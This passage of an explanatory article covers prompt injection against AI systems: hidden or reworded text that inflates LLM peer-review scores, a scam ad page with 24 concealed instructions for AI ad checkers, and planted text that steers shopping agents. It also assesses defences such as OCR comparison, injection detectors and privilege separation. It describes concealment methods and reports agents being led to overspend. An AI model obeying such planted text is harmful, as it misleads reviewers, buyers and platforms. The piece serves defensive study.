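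Other researchers found the same leniency. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) raised acceptance rates to as much as 100% with simple instructions, but many of the models already accepted over 95% of papers without them. A hidden request tested in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the requests found in real papers and couldn't show that it worked, because the model's rating was very high without it.

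*Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted text into 50 rejected papers, which leave more room for improvement than accepted ones, and found that the text strongly influenced every review system tested. Most of the papers were originally submitted to ICLR 2025.

An author can also raise the score without instructing the model. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstract and left the science unchanged. The strongest version raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper. GPT-5.4 Mini had raised none of Li and colleagues' papers to 8 when told to be positive, so a model that resists hidden commands can still respond to flattering prose. Rewording is much closer to a good word attack than to prompt injection, and an editor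 would have trouble telling it from ordinary revision.

### A scam ad with 24 hidden instructions

Ad platforms can use language models to decide whether an ad or the page behind it breaks their rules. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained hidden instructions for an AI checker to approve the ad, along with false claims that a compliance team had already validated it.

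The page contained 24 attempts to deliver this message. Some used transparent text or text outside the visible part of the page. Others encoded the message or used a script to add it after a delay, so that a checker reading only the original code would miss it. The scammer probably used so many methods because they didn't know how the checker read web pages.

Unit 42 called this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading of its March 2026 report, but wrote in the text below that it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an ad checker in use. The page is good evidence that somebody tried, but there is no public evidence that a platform approved the ad because of the instructions, or even that a language model reviewed it.

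Unit 42's report puts attempts to get past content checks at 9.5% of its cases in the text but 5.5% in the chart. The largest category, at 28.6%, was instructions to produce irrelevant output, some of them jokes or protests against automated copying. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks and so gains if customers worry about them.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) tested instructions found on live websites. Models followed these instructions in up to 8% of cases, with the highest rate among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models followed them less often when the page kept its structure, which shows, for example, whether a sentence belongs to a heading or a comment.

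### Text planted for shopping agents

An AI shopping agent reads product pages written by sellers who want it to choose their product. Unit 42 found several sites with text apparently written for AI agents. A Costa Rican spa's website had hidden instructions to write only positive reviews and claim that the spa was better than its competitors. A page imitating a betting company had visible footer text instructing models to recommend it as the only trusted site. Another page had text meant to make an agent buy running shoes, and a website's code included instructions for agents to sign users up for a paid plan.

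Unit 42 did not report that any agent bought the shoes or the plan. The instructions on the shoe page referred to a test. That may have been a trick to make an agent obey, but the page could equally have been an experiment.

Laboratory tests show that planted text can make a shopping agent overspend. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent was told to buy a cheap shirt and could see one for $13.71. After the researchers added sales talk to the search results and product pages, such as a claim that premium shirts lasted three times as long, the agent spent $49.99. Across the tests, such text moved agents towards options that cost two to three times as much. The sales talk contained no command, so a detector that looks for instructions would probably miss it. It would also be hard to ban, since shops have long written this way for human customers.

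Signing payments doesn't prevent hidden instructions from misleading an agent that shops for a buyer. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examined Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographic signatures to record what a buyer has authorised an agent to purchase. In the attack, a merchant's product description contains a hidden instruction to rank that product first. This misleads the agent before the purchase is authorised, so the signatures can be genuine even though the agent chose the wrong product.

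Many experiments make the attack easier than it would be in a large shop. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) points out that earlier studies showed the model all the candidate products at once. A real shopping assistant first runs a search and passes only some of the results to the model, so planted text has no effect unless the product is among them. A seller might therefore need to influence the search as well as the model. None of these tests or sightings involved an agent that buys advertising space, but an agent that read sellers' descriptions of their websites would be exposed to the same attack.

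### Finding planted text

The simplest defence is to compare what a person can see with what the model receives. Lin recommends that journals turn each page into an image, run text recognition on it, and compare the result with the text extracted directly from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspicious. This should also catch the altered font in Li and colleagues' experiment, because the image shows a copyright notice while the extracted text contains an instruction. Legitimate files can also contain invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so a person has to check the differences.

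Hidden text is common enough to make the check useful. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detection tool that found instructions in CVs and theses as well as research papers. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, then hid more after being caught. But the check can't find instructions in visible text, which was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. The check also can't help against Gal's reworded abstracts.

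Another option is a second model trained to recognise injected instructions. *SafeReview* (2026) tested a freely available one, Llama Prompt Guard 2, against the strongest attack in the study. The detector missed 88.1% of the attacked papers and wrongly flagged 10.6% of the clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 submissions contained hidden instructions, it would find about 12 of them and flag about 1,050 clean papers. A flagged paper would be only slightly more likely than a randomly chosen one to contain hidden instructions.

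The detector scored each paper in small pieces and used the highest score, which helps explain the false positives. If a paper has 100 pieces and the errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags one piece in 900 will flag more than 10% of honest papers. A higher threshold reduced the false positives to 8.2%, but the detector missed 91.1% of the attacks. When the researchers gave every flagged paper the lowest rating, the ratings became less reliable than with no defence, as measured by a rank correlation that fell from 0.414 to 0.270.

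*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) reports much better results from a different detector that also checks papers in pieces. This detector caught most attacks without affecting reviews of clean papers, and it also worked against character strings optimised using a model's gradients. Since both detectors divide papers into pieces, doing so isn't enough by itself. As with robust image models, good results against known attacks may not last once an attacker studies the defence.

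A reviewer could also warn the model that the paper may contain hidden instructions. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* found this defence weak because the model receives the warning and the attack in the same stream of text, so an attacker can write something that overrides the warning. The warning also changed the reviews of papers without hidden instructions. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) instead asked the model to search for injected text before reviewing. In one example, a hidden instruction had raised a paper's rating from 8 to 10. With the defence, the model found the instruction and gave the paper a 6. The study counts this as a success, but the new rating was two points below the original, so the model may have punished the author for the instruction.

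### Limiting what the text can do

Developers can try to make models treat a document only as data. An early method, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from trusted instructions. Developers also train newer models to prioritise some sources of instructions over others, and include examples of attacks in the training. Unit 42 says such training reduces known attacks "to some extent".

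Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The hidden request raised between 26% and 96% of low scores with GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and between 8% and 22% with GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, depending on the conference. The models differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was released even later, in May 2026, but was among the easiest to influence.

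The main test also used only one well-known instruction, which developers have had plenty of time to train against. When Li and colleagues varied the wording for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest version almost completely controlled the result, while weaker ones had much less effect. An adaptive attacker would try different wordings on GPT-5.4 too, so its low figures are best read as resistance to a familiar attack.

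Developers can also separate the model that reads untrusted text from the one that makes decisions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tested this approach on a shopping agent attacked through a product review. The first model may pass on only limited kinds of data, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list. If it has to report a star rating from 1 to 5, an instruction in the review can't reach the second model. But a false review can still change the rating, and the agent may then choose the wrong product.

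*Beyond Imitation* provides weak evidence that separation also helps with peer review. In part of the test, one system's scores changed less than those of other systems, possibly because the model that gave the final verdict never received the injected text. But the injected text still strongly influenced that system's written reviews.

A more dependable measure is to limit what the model may decide. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a program that summarises product reviews but can't buy anything. A planted review may produce a bad recommendation, but the customer still has to make the purchase. An ad platform could similarly let a model block an ad but never approve one that another check had flagged. The scammer behind the glasses would then gain less from a successful instruction, though the platform would also save less labour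 than it hoped.

The AI research association AAAI has taken this approach to peer review. Starting with its 2026 conference, every paper receives an AI-written review alongside the human ones, but the AI review contains no score, and people make the final decision.

Human checks work best when the person looks at the original material. Gal warns that an inflated AI review could move an editor's recommendation from rejection towards acceptance. The editor has no way to notice the inflation without first reading the paper and forming an independent opinion to compare with the review.
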